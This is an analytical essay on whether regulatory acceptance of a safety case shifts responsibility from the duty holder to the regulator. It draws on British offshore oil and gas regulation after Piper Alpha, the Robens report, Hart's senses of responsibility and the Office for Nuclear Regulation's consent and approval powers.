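# Whether regulatory acceptance of a safety case shifts responsibility from operator to regulator

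## Safety cases, duty holders and the meanings of responsibility

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a particular installation or activity is adequately safe in a stated setting. A company that runs an oil platform in British waters must submit one to a government regulator, and it may not start work until the regulator has accepted it. British law still leaves the responsibility for safety with the company. But if government experts have read its reasoning and let it go ahead, the company may come to feel that some of the responsibility has passed to them, and after an accident it may want a court to agree. The question of whether acceptance shifts responsibility developed around oil and nuclear power. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because developers have started to write safety cases and outside bodies have started to review them.

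### What a safety case contains and who reads it

An offshore platform concentrates many hazards in a small space. Mansfield, in *Proposed Offshore Safety Cases*, compared one to a refinery, a power station, a dock and a hotel sharing an island often smaller than a football field. Workers live there for a week or two at a time and cannot walk away from a fire.

The writer of a safety case assesses that danger in order: what could go wrong, how likely and how bad it would be, whether the safeguards are good enough to prevent it or limit the damage, and whether the emergency arrangements would still work if those safeguards failed. For a gas leak, the operator would estimate how often the pipework leaks, how often a leak ignites, how far the fire would spread and whether smoke would reach the living quarters. It would then have to show that people could reach a refuge, and that the refuge would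 protect them until boats or helicopters took them off.

The duty holder, the person on whom the law places the safety duty, writes the safety case. Offshore, this is the operator or owner, and on a nuclear site it is the company that holds the site licence. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main regulator of safety at work, reads the safety cases for offshore platforms. Tony Barrell ran HSE's offshore division when the present system began. According to his *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, the division had 226 staff by April 1992, including 108 inspectors, and hoped to have about 400 staff two years later. Preparing a safety case was supposed to teach the operator's own managers what could go wrong on their platform and how to control it, and Barrell did not think the document existed mainly for the inspectors' benefit.

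Most British workplaces can open without a safety regulator's permission, though an inspector may visit later. HSE's *Permissioning and licensing* reserves the term "permissioning" for work with significant hazard, risk or public concern, such as work where a single chain of events could kill several people. That work may start or continue only when HSE has given consent, granted a licence or accepted a safety case. Offshore, the permission takes the form of acceptance, which is roughly a judgement that the arrangements in the safety case are likely to keep the operator within the law if it carries them out.

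A regulator can also receive a safety case without giving permission for anything. This was the arrangement for Britain's large chemical plants under 1984 regulations. Mansfield noted that operators only had to submit a case, and that although HSE commented on cases that looked inadequate, nobody took its silence as acceptance. Safety case regimes therefore differ in whether the regulator, after reading the case, must decide to accept or reject it.

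### Where the principle comes from

The idea that the duty holder stays responsible is older than offshore safety cases. In 1970, when about 1,000 people a year were dying at work in Britain, the government appointed a committee under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, to look at the whole system of workplace safety. Its report of 1972, *Safety and Health at Work*, is usually known as the Robens report. (A complete copy is attached to a letter by Payne (2018), in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*, which he wrote for a parliamentary inquiry in Queensland.)

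The committee thought there was too much law. It counted nine groups of statutes with nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules, and thought this volume did psychological harm by teaching people to see safety as "a matter of detailed rules imposed by external agencies". In its view, employers and workers waited for the inspector and became apathetic, and it called apathy the most important single reason for accidents at work. As evidence of the limits of rules, it cited a 1966 exercise in which factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months and could attribute only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents to clear breaches of regulations. The committee concluded that the primary responsibility lay "with those who create the risks and those who work with them".

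Two less famous passages of the Robens report, written twenty years before the first offshore safety case, bear more directly on whether acceptance shifts responsibility. Some witnesses wanted the law to make every large firm appoint a safety officer. The committee was wary because a compulsory appointment can lead everyone else to act as though they had less responsibility themselves. Witnesses also wanted licences for many kinds of premises and people, and the committee replied that relying too much on licensing might encourage the idea that the licensing authority was primarily responsible for control.

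The Robens committee saw a danger in licensing but still recommended it for high-hazard installations and particularly dangerous work, reasoning that it gives tight control and a powerful sanction. It judged the risk worth taking where an accident could be very large. People who quote Robens against permissioning tend to omit this recommendation.

The committee's worry was plausible and may be right, but it was a judgement formed over two years of hearings and visits, and the committee had no measurements of how licensing changes behaviour. The judgement was not neutral either. Ashton (2022), in *Reflections on Robens*, draws on the work of Chris Sirrs, who went through the committee's background papers and found that it leaned heavily on the views of its sponsoring department. The factory inspectorate already believed that a mass of detailed law might inhibit self-help by industry. The committee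 gave little consideration to the trade unions' wish for more inspectors and higher fines.

### The general duties and "reasonably practicable"

Parliament turned the principle into law two years later. Under section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, every employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of all his employees, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under section 3, he must run his business so that it does not expose other people to risk, with the same qualification. Section 3 matters a good deal offshore, where contractors supply many of the technicians and most of the drilling and construction crews. The "general duties" in both sections specify a result and leave the employer to find the means, so he cannot discharge them by completing a government checklist. Neither section makes an exception for an employer whose plans an official has approved.

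The whole system depends on what "reasonably practicable" means. As Barrell put it, the duty holder may weigh the risk against the time, trouble, cost and physical difficulty of avoiding it, and may stop when these are so out of proportion to the risk that it would be unreasonable to insist on further measures. The usual reading comes from the Court of Appeal's 1949 decision in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. Under that reading, the disproportion must be gross, so a measure is still compulsory if its burden only slightly outweighs its benefit.

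As a rough formula, let *C* be the cost of a measure and *B* the value of the harm it would be expected to prevent. An ordinary cost-benefit test tells the operator to stop when *C* is greater than *B*. The British test lets it stop only when

*C* > *d* × *B*,

where *d* is some number well above 1 that stands for gross disproportion. No statute fixes *d*. Suppose, with invented figures, that a blast wall costs £3 million and would prevent harm worth £2 million. An accountant would leave it out. If *d* is 3, the threshold is £6 million and the operator has to build the wall.

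What is reasonably practicable changes as costs fall and knowledge grows, so a measure that nobody could reasonably demand in the year a safety case is accepted may be compulsory five years later. The duty holder also bears the burden of proving that it did everything reasonably practicable, which makes it tempting to point to a regulator who looked at the same facts and asked for nothing more.

### Piper Alpha and the step of acceptance

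On 6 July 1988, gas exploded in the compression module of Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform operated by Occidental Petroleum. Fires spread and destroyed the platform, and 167 men died. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, conducted a 13-month inquiry (Vielvoye, 1990) and made 106 recommendations. John Wakeham, the Secretary of State for Energy, presented them to the House of Commons on 12 November 1990 (Hansard, 1990). Lord Cullen had attributed the disaster to failures of communication and weak management control. Occidental's senior managers had been too easily satisfied that all was well. Wakeham's department had inspected the platform regularly, but the system put too little emphasis on how the company managed safety.

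Lord Cullen's first recommendation, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that regulations should require the operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. He also wanted the regulator to have to accept the case, and no new installation to begin operating until it had. The government agreed to all of this. The resulting regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to HSE. HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* still described preparing a case and submitting it for acceptance as the inquiry's central recommendation.

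Some commenters on the draft regulations objected to acceptance because onshore plants were not subject to it. Barrell replied that it would be inconsistent to make an operator demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate and then decline to say whether it had succeeded. He also argued that offshore workers deserved an extra level of assurance because they were isolated and exposed.

The second answer is hard to reconcile with the principle that acceptance shifts no responsibility. If a worker may take some comfort from HSE's acceptance of the case, it is hard to see why a manager on the same installation should take none. Barrell's reason for leaving responsibility with operators raises a similar difficulty. He wrote that it lies with them "first and foremost" because in the end only they can put effective safety management in place on their installations. But a regulator that can forbid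 a platform to start also has some control, so by the same argument it ought to have some of the responsibility, which the words "first and foremost" allow.

In the trade press, *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) described the reform as "transferring safety responsibility to the operator", with safety cases that the authorities must approve. Wakeham had told the Commons that the primary responsibility "has always been, and will always remain, with the operator". These statements can both be right. Under the older rules, officials had worked out the precautions and operators had followed them. Under the reform, operators would have to work out the precautions themselves, but they already had the legal duty to be safe.

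### Five things the word can mean

The same thing happened between government and opposition in the House. Frank Dobson, replying for the opposition, said that responsibility for safety in the North Sea was also the government's, and complained that there were only eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. He demanded that Occidental be prosecuted and asked the government to pay the legal costs of the dead men's relatives at the inquiry. Wakeham repeated that the operator had the primary responsibility and said he had sent the report to the Lord Advocate, Scotland's chief prosecutor. For much of the time the two men were using "responsibility" in different senses, although they seem to be arguing over who was responsible.

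At least five of those things matter here.

- *Legal duty*: the obligation to keep the platform safe, which exists every day whether or not anything goes wrong.
- *Criminal liability*: exposure to prosecution and punishment for failing in a duty.
- *Civil liability*: the obligation to compensate people for their losses.
- *Answerability*: having to explain oneself to an inquiry, to Parliament or to the public, even when no penalty follows.
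- *Vigilance*: the effort an operator itself puts into looking for flaws in its safety case and its plant.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) gives the classic account of four senses of responsibility, using a story about a sea captain. The captain is responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, which is role-responsibility, the duties that come with a position. He gets drunk and loses the ship, so he is responsible for the loss in the causal sense, as a storm could be. If doctors find him sane, he is responsible for his actions, which is capacity-responsibility. A court may also find him responsible for the deaths and punish him or make him pay compensation, which is liability-responsibility.

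An operator's legal duty is a role-responsibility in Hart's sense. Criminal and civil liability are both forms of liability-responsibility, but they are treated separately here because one can arise without the other. Breach of the general duties of the 1974 Act is a crime even if nobody gets hurt, but under section 47 it gives an injured person no right to sue, so any claim needs another ground. Answerability is close to what Hart took to be the root of the word "responsibility", since to respond once meant to rebut an accusation. Vigilance corresponds to his remark that we also call people responsible when they think about their duties and make serious efforts to fulfil them. Capacity, in the sense of mental competence, matters less when the operator is a company.

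Later philosophers, including Ibo van de Poel, have divided these senses of responsibility into forward-looking and backward-looking kinds. The first concerns what someone should now see to, and the second concerns who must answer, pay or be punished for what has already happened. Duty and vigilance are forward-looking, while liability and answerability are mostly backward-looking. The two kinds affect each other, since a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. If acceptance of a safety case protected the operator after an accident, it could make the operator less vigilant beforehand, even if the operator's duty stayed the same.

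Vigilance differs from the other meanings of responsibility because it is a fact about behaviour. Parliament can place a legal duty on an operator, but it cannot make an engineer look twice at a drawing. A minister who says that responsibility remains with the operator may therefore be right about the law even if the operator's staff have stopped checking. The Robens committee was worried about what people had come to believe and do, and replying that the law is clear does not address that worry.

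### Shift and addition

When a regulator accepts a safety case, it may become more responsible, in one of these senses, without the operator becoming less so. Responsibility *shifts* if the operator loses what the regulator gains, and is *added* if the regulator gains some while the operator keeps all of its own. A worse outcome is also possible, in which the operator loses some responsibility and the regulator gains none. This could happen if managers relax because an inspector has read the safety case, while the inspector turns to other cases.

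One party can take on a legal duty without reducing anyone else's, though people often talk as if responsibility could only shift. Under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the employer has duties towards its workers, whoever controls the premises has duties towards others who work there, and the company that designed the equipment has duties too. One badly designed compressor could put all three in breach. Punishment works in a similar way, since a court that fines one company can still fine another.

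Compensation can be divided between defendants. A widow's loss is a certain size and she may recover it only once, so if a second defendant has to pay part of it, the first can end up paying less. Answerability is only partly divisible. Lord Cullen criticised both Occidental and the Department of Energy, and criticism of one did not excuse the other, but newspapers and committees have limited attention and a company may be glad to share it. Vigilance might even rise on both sides, if an operator that expects a sceptical regulator checks its own work harder before submitting it.

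Lawmakers can shift responsibility when they want to, as section 6 of the 1974 Act shows. A company that designs equipment for work may get a written undertaking from the customer to take specified steps that will make it safe. The undertaking relieves the designer of the matching duty, as far as is reasonable. Section 5, since repealed, comes closer to official permission. It required whoever controlled certain premises to use the best practicable means to prevent noxious emissions. After a 1991 amendment, that duty ceased to apply to a listed industrial process once the authority had decided on the application to authorise it, and separate environmental rules governed the process from then on. The operator exchanged one set of obligations for another, and the duty did not pass to the official who signed the authorisation. Sections 2 and 3 contain no provision for lifting their duties in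 either of these ways.

### Two platforms

An example helps distinguish the senses of responsibility. The same firm built two identical platforms, A and B, and their operators wrote identical safety cases. Each operator sent its case to a competent regulator. Platform A's regulator had to accept the case before work could start, and did so. Platform B operates under rules like those for onshore chemical plants in the 1980s, so its regulator received the case but had no decision to make.

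Both platforms have the same flaw. The cable that controls the fire pumps runs through the gas compression module, so an explosion there would disable the pumps just when they were needed. The safety case describes the pumps as protected. Anyone who compared the cable drawing with the module plan would see the mistake, and rerouting the cable would cost little relative to the risk. Nobody has done either. One night gas explodes on both platforms, the pumps fail and people die.

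Acceptance might make a difference in each of the five senses.

| Sense | What acceptance might have changed on Platform A |
|---|---|
| Legal duty | Did the operator owe its workers anything less on the day after acceptance than on the day before? Did the regulator come to owe them something? |
| Criminal liability | Can the operator defend itself by saying that a competent regulator read the same drawings and asked for nothing more? |
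| Civil liability | Can the bereaved claim from the regulator as well, and if they can, does the operator pay less? |
| Answerability | The regulator now has to explain a decision as well as an accident. Does the operator have less explaining to do as a result? |
| Vigilance | Did the operator's engineers stop looking for mistakes sooner than their colleagues on Platform B? |

The example suits the first four questions. The flaw, the document and the deaths are the same on both platforms, so any difference in the outcome must come from acceptance. The example is less suited to the question of vigilance, because it assumes that neither operator found the misplaced cable, and the dispute is about whether acceptance makes an operator less likely to find it. A fair comparison would start earlier, with many pairs of platforms whose cables might or might not be in the wrong place, and would count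 how many mistakes each group caught and when. It would also have to count in favour of acceptance every flaw that an assessor spotted or that an operator fixed because it knew an assessor was coming.

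## What acceptance means for offshore installations

The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 replaced the original 1992 rules, which followed the Piper Alpha disaster, and now apply only to internal waters, such as estuaries. Further out, operators work under the Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015, which carried a European directive into British law and extended the accidents that a safety case must cover to include major environmental damage. For oil and gas, HSE and the Secretary of State decide jointly on safety cases as the "competent authority".

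Since 6 April 2026, the same regime has covered installations that store carbon dioxide beneath the seabed or produce hydrogen offshore, according to HSE's *Regulating carbon capture utilisation and storage and offshore hydrogen production*. HSE alone decides whether to accept their safety cases.

The 2015 Regulations attach many consequences to acceptance but do not define it. Its meaning has to come partly from those consequences and partly from what HSE, in its guidance, claims to be judging.

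### From submission to decision

An operator planning a production platform first deals with the regulator at the design stage, when it sends a design notification. It must send this early enough to act on anything the regulator raises within three months. The regulator must reply with comments or state that it has none, but it does not accept or reject the design. *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, an HSE instruction to inspectors usually cited as SPC/ENF/158, explains that an operator that considers a comment but does not act on it may have broken no law, though its safety case may later prove unacceptable.

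Regulation 16 requires the safety case to contain enough detail to demonstrate that the management system is adequate to keep the installation within the law and that there are proper arrangements for auditing that system. The case must also demonstrate that the duty holder has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and assessed the risks, and that suitable measures have been, or will be, taken to control them. The words "or will be" allow a case to rely on equipment and procedures that do not yet exist.

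Acceptance is only one of the ways in which the Regulations let work go ahead.

| What the duty holder sends | How long beforehand | What must happen before the work starts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case for a production installation | Six months | The authority accepts it |
| Safety case for a non-production installation, such as a drilling rig | Three months | The authority accepts it |
| Revision that makes a material change | Three months, or six weeks for a combined operation | The authority accepts it |
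| Notification of a well operation | 21 days, or ten for some work without drilling | The authority does not object |
| Notification of a combined operation between installations | 21 days | The authority does not object |

The authority can shorten any of these periods. A drilling crew may start a well if the regulator does not respond, but the platform it works from could not have started operating without a positive decision.

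HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2021) sets out how officials reach that decision. The timetable allows 180 days for a production installation and 90 for other cases. In the first fortnight, an assessment manager reviews the whole submission and returns it if it is unlikely to be accepted. The manager then tells specialists which parts to assess, and they must keep to that scope. Specialists who find a problem raise a formal "assessment issue", which the duty holder has to answer. The manager combines their findings into a recommendation, and in the last five days a designated decision maker accepts or refuses the case. HSE has a separate procedure for "finely balanced decisions", so some cases are only narrowly accepted.

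The specialists do not have to reassess anything that HSE accepted earlier. This saves effort, but a passage can stay in force through several revisions without the regulator reading it critically again. If an assessor missed something in the original case, nothing in the routine procedure would lead another assessor to review it.

### What the operator takes on afterwards

The Regulations require the duty holder to ensure that nobody operates an installation until its safety case has been accepted, so the duty holder commits an offence if anyone does. HSE notes in SPC/ENF/158 that a late or incomplete submission is not in itself an offence. Inspectors who find an installation operating without an accepted case usually start with an improvement notice, but they should also consider prosecution.

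Acceptance changes the legal status of a safety case. The Regulations define a "current safety case" as one that the authority has accepted, and regulation 28 requires the duty holder to follow the procedures and arrangements in it that may affect people's health and safety or the environment. If an operator proposes in its safety case to test its fire pumps every week, the weekly test becomes compulsory once the case is accepted. Skipping it can then be a crime, even if a monthly test would have satisfied the general duties in the 1974 Act. The operator has a defence if following the procedure would have been worse for safety and there was no time to revise the case. It also has a defence if somebody else on the installation failed in a legal duty to cooperate and the operator had taken every reasonable precaution.

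The first legal effect of acceptance is to add to the operator's duties. The operator must keep the promises in its safety case as well as keep people safe.

The duty holder must also keep the safety case up to date, revising it whenever appropriate, including when there is a material change to the installation. It can make minor revisions itself, but a revision that makes a material change has no effect until the authority accepts it. Under the Regulations, moving a production platform to a new location is a material change, but no well operation is. Under the 2005 rules, operators could start construction work for a major modification without acceptance. They needed it before bringing the modified plant into use, by which time they might have spent most of the money.

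The duty holder must thoroughly review the whole case at least every five years and send the authority a summary with the results. The authority does not have to accept the review. An accepted case therefore has no expiry date, and unless the authority intervenes, the duty holder is responsible for finding out whether it still holds after five or ten years.

The authority can order a review of the safety case at any time. It can also direct the duty holder to revise the case, giving its reasons and at least 28 days. If the revisions are not good enough, it can suspend the case, which stops the installation from operating. Under Regulation 26, if the authority forms the opinion that the measures proposed in a safety case are insufficient to meet the law, and notifies the duty holder, the installation must not operate until the authority changes its opinion. Acceptance therefore gives the operator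 no right to continue operating, however much it has spent in reliance on it.

The operator must also act without waiting to be told. Under regulation 29, if one of its activities significantly increases the risk of a major accident, it must reduce the risk to as low as is reasonably practicable, suspending the activity if necessary, and tell the authority within 24 hours. This applies even if the accepted case describes the activity. Regulation 7 also requires operators to take account of their "primary responsibility" for controlling major accident risks when they write their corporate policy on preventing accidents. The phrase refers to an existing responsibility and does not create one.

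When a new duty holder takes over an installation, regulation 2 treats whatever the previous one did to comply as if the new one had done it. A buyer can therefore inherit an accepted safety case that none of its managers wrote. It would presumably have to revise the parts about its own management system, but it need not repeat the reasoning about the hazards. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that writing a safety case educates the people who run the platform.

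### What HSE says it is judging

HSE's guidance booklet L154, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)(Safety Case etc) Regulations 2015* (2015), explains acceptance in paragraphs 11 and 12. Acceptance means that the authority judges the duty holder's approach to be capable of controlling risk to the necessary degree, if the duty holder implements it as described. The authority does not confirm the outcomes of that approach or guarantee that the installation is safe.

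This account follows a policy statement on permissioning regimes by the Health and Safety Commission, the body that then oversaw HSE. Nuclear Engineering International reported the consultation on a draft. Vic Coleman, who led the review at HSE, said that the Commission wanted to make its approach to high-hazard industries more transparent, and that respondents to a discussion document in 2000 had asked for clearer reasons for imposing permissioning on an industry. Brightmine's *HSC finalises permissioning principles for major risks* reports that the Commission later settled the policy. By then HSE had been accepting offshore safety cases for years, so the general policy largely described an established practice.

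Guidance and policy are not law, so a court would have to interpret the Regulations for itself, and it might note that HSE benefits from a modest reading of its own decision. But HSE also described acceptance modestly in its instructions to inspectors, who had nothing to gain from a disclaimer. SPC/ENF/158 tells them to use their professional judgement in accepting a case, and warns that acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe". To be acceptable, a case has to make a reasoned argument for health and safety. "Demonstrate" means show rather than prove, so information that is convincing on its face should normally be enough, and inspectors should prefer judgement to extensive scrutiny. They base acceptance on the document and the operator's answers to their questions, and "no verification is involved".

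HSE's legal adviser considered the following a reasonable basis for deciding that a case is acceptable:

- On major accident hazards, there is no evidence on the face of it of more than trivial breaches of the law, or else the case contains an improvement plan for each breach.
- The case contains all the factual information that the Regulations require.
- Its demonstrations are not deficient. A demonstration is deficient if the management system is unlikely to ensure compliance, if the audit arrangements are unlikely to achieve their purpose, if flaws in identifying hazards or assessing risks are likely to invalidate the basis for the operator's decisions, or if further measures to reduce risk are reasonably practicable.

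HSE wrote these criteria for the 2005 Regulations, but the 2015 Regulations require much the same demonstrations, with the environment added. Under the first criterion, HSE can accept a case that identifies breaches of the law, provided it contains a plan to correct each one. Acceptance therefore cannot be a finding that the installation already complies.

In court, the duty holder must prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. To get its safety case accepted, it only has to show this well enough to satisfy a professional reader who checks none of the facts. HSE could therefore accept a safety case without making a mistake, and the duty holder could still fail to prove in court that it did everything reasonably practicable.

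An assessor could have found the misplaced fire-pump cable on the imaginary Platform A from the cable drawing, but the drawing may not have been in the submission. Under HSE's 2006 *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, a safety case should be a self-contained document that presents the main arguments succinctly, with enough detail to make them convincing, but the operator may refer to material held elsewhere. If the cable drawing was in an engineering file onshore, HSE could have followed its procedure properly and still accepted the case.

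### Certificates of fitness and onshore safety reports

Before the reforms of the 1990s, each offshore installation needed a certificate of fitness. The requirement came from 1974 regulations on construction and survey, which Barrell listed in 1992 among the offshore rules still in force. The government had appointed several certifying authorities to issue the certificates, mostly ship classification societies such as Lloyd's Register. Their surveyors assessed the design and examined the structure and equipment during construction and at intervals afterwards. This review was stronger than acceptance in that it reached a conclusion about the installation itself. It was also narrower, because a surveyor could certify an installation as sound without assessing whether its managers were competent.

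Verification schemes took over this work. Under the 2015 Regulations, the duty holder must set up a scheme in which an independent and competent verifier examines the parts of the installation that could cause a major accident if they failed, or that are meant to prevent or limit one, such as fire pumps. The verifier looks at the equipment, the design documents and work in progress, and reports to the duty holder, which must take appropriate action and record it. The verifier is therefore more likely than HSE to find the misplaced cable on Platform A.

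Unlike the old certifying authorities, the verifier certifies nothing to the government, and HSE told its inspectors that the verifier has no duties under the safety case regulations. The operator or owner remains responsible for running an effective scheme. Reformers kept the outside examination but removed the certificate to stop operators from relying on it.

The regulations do allow blame to move from the operator to someone else in one way. Under regulation 14, an operator accused of failing in its verification duties has a defence if it can prove that the offence was due to somebody who was not its employee, and that it took all reasonable precautions itself. Prosecutors can then pursue the other person. But the defence covers only the rules on verification and on the similar examination of wells. It does not apply to the duty to have an accepted safety case or to charges under the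 general duties of the 1974 Act.

Large onshore chemical sites undergo a weaker form of review. The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH), which succeeded the 1984 rules that Mansfield described, require the most hazardous sites to produce a safety report. The authorities examine the report and tell the operator their conclusions, but they do not formally accept it. They can stop an operation if its safety measures are seriously deficient. HSE describes safety reports on the same page as its permissioning regimes, although the reports lead to none of the permissions that HSE uses to define permissioning.

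Barrell argued that it would be inconsistent to demand a demonstration without ruling on it. In 1992 this argument applied only offshore, because onshore reports merely had to give information. HSE now says that the purpose of an onshore safety report is to demonstrate that the site can control major accident risks effectively, yet these reports still do not require acceptance. Either the onshore regime is inconsistent in the way Barrell described, or a regulator can sensibly ask for a demonstration without ruling on it. The second seems more plausible, since experts can read a document closely, criticise it and force improvements whether or not they must formally accept it. If so, acceptance need not involve closer scrutiny than an onshore report receives. Acceptance certainly adds the requirement for a favourable decision, whereas the operator of a new onshore site must wait for the authorities'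 conclusions but may then start unless they prohibit it.

### How far acceptance differs from approval

HSE's account of acceptance depends on a distinction between judging an approach and judging whether the installation is safe. The last of the legal adviser's criteria makes that distinction harder to maintain. Under it, a demonstration is deficient if further risk reduction measures are reasonably practicable. The general duties of the 1974 Act require the duty holder to take every such measure, so an assessor who applies the criterion seriously has to form a view on the same question that a court would decide after an accident.

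Other HSE material supports the same conclusion. APOSC expects an operator to identify a range of possible further measures, analyse what each would contribute to safety, evaluate whether each is reasonably practicable and explain how those that are will be carried out. The 2005 Regulations replaced an explicit requirement to demonstrate that risks were as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) with one to demonstrate compliance with the law. HSE told the industry that this did not lower the standard, because the same test is a key feature of the primary legislation. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which HSE wrote for the directorate that dealt with hazardous installations, assumes that the directorate's staff make ALARP decisions on particular cases. In an earlier copy of the note, HSE warned that public trust would suffer unless the directorate did its job of ensuring that duty holders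 "have put in place all necessary measures". It is difficult to ensure that without judging whether the measures are good enough.

HSE's assessors in the 1990s dealt with the technical substance of safety cases. Brighton, Fearnley and Brearley (1995), in *HSE Assessment of Explosion Risk Analysis in Offshore Safety Cases*, reported that HSE had assessed around 250 cases in two years. The paper also reviewed the methods operators used to analyse explosions and the points that caused most difficulty for acceptance. At more than ten cases a month, though, the assessors cannot have redone much of the analysis.

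Despite all this, the distinction can hold when the facts in the safety case are wrong. Take the imaginary £3 million blast wall again, with gross disproportion set at three times the harm it would prevent. Suppose the operator underestimates how often its pipework leaks and puts that harm at £0.8 million. Three times that is £2.4 million, so on these figures the operator may leave the wall out. An assessor checks the reasoning, finds the leak rate believable and accepts the case. Both have reasoned correctly, but from a number that only the operator could have checked. If the harm is really worth £2 million, as in the earlier example, the wall was compulsory. The operator is then in breach of its duty, although HSE judged reasonable practicability in good faith and acceptance did not conceal any disagreement between them.

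Acceptance also does not cover an operator's failure to do what the safety case describes. If the case promises a wall, the regulator's judgement is conditional on the operator building it.

Now suppose that every figure is right and the operator implements the case in full. The operator and the assessor look at the same evidence and both think that a cost of four times the benefit is grossly disproportionate. After an explosion, a prosecutor argues that it was not. "We accepted the approach and did not confirm the outcome" would describe this poorly, because the assessor considered the choice now in dispute and did not object to it. Lawyers can still say that the duty belonged to the operator throughout, and the Regulations support them, but they cannot say that the regulator never judged the matter.

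HSE has a partial answer in the Regulations. Under regulation 26, the authority must form an opinion that the measures are insufficient before it can prohibit operation on that ground. Accepting a case implies that it has not formed such an opinion, which is weaker than having decided that the measures are sufficient. Even so, a platform may start producing oil once its case is accepted.

That practical effect may explain why people in the industry often ignore the distinction. In *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*, Hudson, then an HSE official, told readers of a trade magazine that it would soon be an offence to operate without a safety case "approved" by HSE. Oil & Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case* likewise says operators need an approved case. Such loose wording proves little about the law, but it is some evidence of how operators understand acceptance.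 HSE inspectors' instructions referred to the same practical effect when they described acceptance as "giving permission".

Acceptance still differs from approval. A regulator that approves something in the strict sense endorses a particular document, rule, design or product. When HSE accepts a safety case, it endorses an argument, based on facts the operator supplied, that the arrangements the operator chose will probably work. The operator can alter the details without asking, and must alter them when they stop being adequate. Most importantly, no regulation treats compliance with an accepted safety case as compliance with the general duties, so an operator that has done everything it promised in the document may still have to take further measures, such as building a wall that nobody asked for.

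## Consent, agreement and approval on nuclear sites

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates safety and security at Britain's civil nuclear sites, has a range of powers with different names rather than a single decision like HSE's acceptance of an offshore safety case. It may use several of them on the same reactor in one year. Some rest on statute, while others exist only because the operator has written them into its own procedures.

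### The licence and the licensee's own safety case

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate a nuclear reactor on a site in Great Britain without a licence for that site, unless the reactor is part of a means of transport. ONR grants the licence to a named company for a defined place and defined installations, according to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2021). The company cannot transfer the licence, which has no expiry date and can last from construction until the site is cleared. A developer needs a licence before pouring the first structural concrete for any building that matters to nuclear safety.

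ONR attaches an almost identical set of 36 conditions to every licence. They cover subjects from fences and warning notices to decommissioning, and ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) reproduces them all. Many require the licensee to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for subjects such as training, and allow ONR to ask to approve parts of those arrangements.

Condition 14 applies this pattern to safety cases. The licensee must have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing them at every stage from design to decommissioning, and must give ONR copies on request. ONR may approve the arrangements, but the condition does not require it to approve or accept a safety case. Under Condition 23, the licensee must produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and must identify in it the limits within which the plant has to stay, which are called operating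 rules.

The licensee also needs a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including at least one who is independent of the licensee's operations. The licensee can reject the committee's advice, but it must tell ONR that it intends to do so and explain why.

Condition 22 covers modifications to existing plant, including changes to a safety case. The licensee must classify each modification by its importance to safety, justify it in writing and, where appropriate, divide the work into stages. ONR can then require its consent before any stage begins. The licensee's classification is therefore important, and ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) warns inspectors that a licensee could put a change in too low a category, or split a large project into several proposals that each look minor.

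### The six primary powers

ONR calls the powers in the licence conditions its primary powers.

| Power | What ONR does with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Brings an optional control into force | Requires consent before each stage of a modification (Condition 22) |
| Approval | Fixes arrangements or a document, so that the licensee cannot change them alone | Approves emergency arrangements (Condition 11) |
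| Consent | Lets the licensee do something that the conditions would otherwise forbid | Allows a reactor to restart after a maintenance shutdown (Condition 30) |
| Direction | Orders the licensee to act or stop | Orders a plant to shut down (Condition 31) |
| Agreement | Relaxes a requirement | Extends the time a reactor may run before its next maintenance shutdown (Condition 30) |
| Notification | Gives formal notice that triggers a duty | Requires a safety case before a new plant operates, which then also needs consent (Condition 21) |

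All six have the force of law because the Act gives ONR the power to attach conditions to a licence. A licensee that fails to comply with one commits an offence. The conditions provide for ONR to modify, revise or withdraw only approvals, directions and consents, but ONR has legal advice that it can do so under all six powers. A consent, like offshore acceptance, therefore gives the operator no permanent right to carry on.

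### What ONR approves and what it permits

ONR approves arrangements and a short list of documents, including operating rules, parts of the maintenance schedule and the terms of reference of the nuclear safety committee. The committee's terms always need approval, but for most of the rest ONR decides which need its approval.

Consent applies to actions, such as moving to the next stage of construction, sending nuclear material off the site or starting up a new plant. The safety case is evidence supporting the licensee's request for consent. The licensee must satisfy ONR that it has adequate procedures for managing safety and that an adequate safety case supports the activity.

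Unlike consent, approval prevents the licensee from altering what ONR has approved unless ONR approves the alteration too. ONR describes this as a way to "freeze" a document. In 2025, it approved revision 26 of the emergency plan for Hunterston B, a Scottish power station whose last fuel had just been removed (*Approval of the Hunterston B nuclear power station site emergency plan*, 2025). If the station's managers then thought of a better way to account for staff in an evacuation, they could not add it to the plan without ONR's approval.

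Once ONR approves a document, the licensee cannot change it without ONR's further approval. This gives ONR more control than HSE gets by accepting an offshore safety case, whose details the operator may change without asking HSE. If responsibility follows control, as Barrell argued about offshore operators, ONR takes on some responsibility by approving the document. This does not reduce the licensee's responsibility, because the licensee must still have adequate arrangements, and no licence condition treats an arrangement as adequate just because ONR has approved it.

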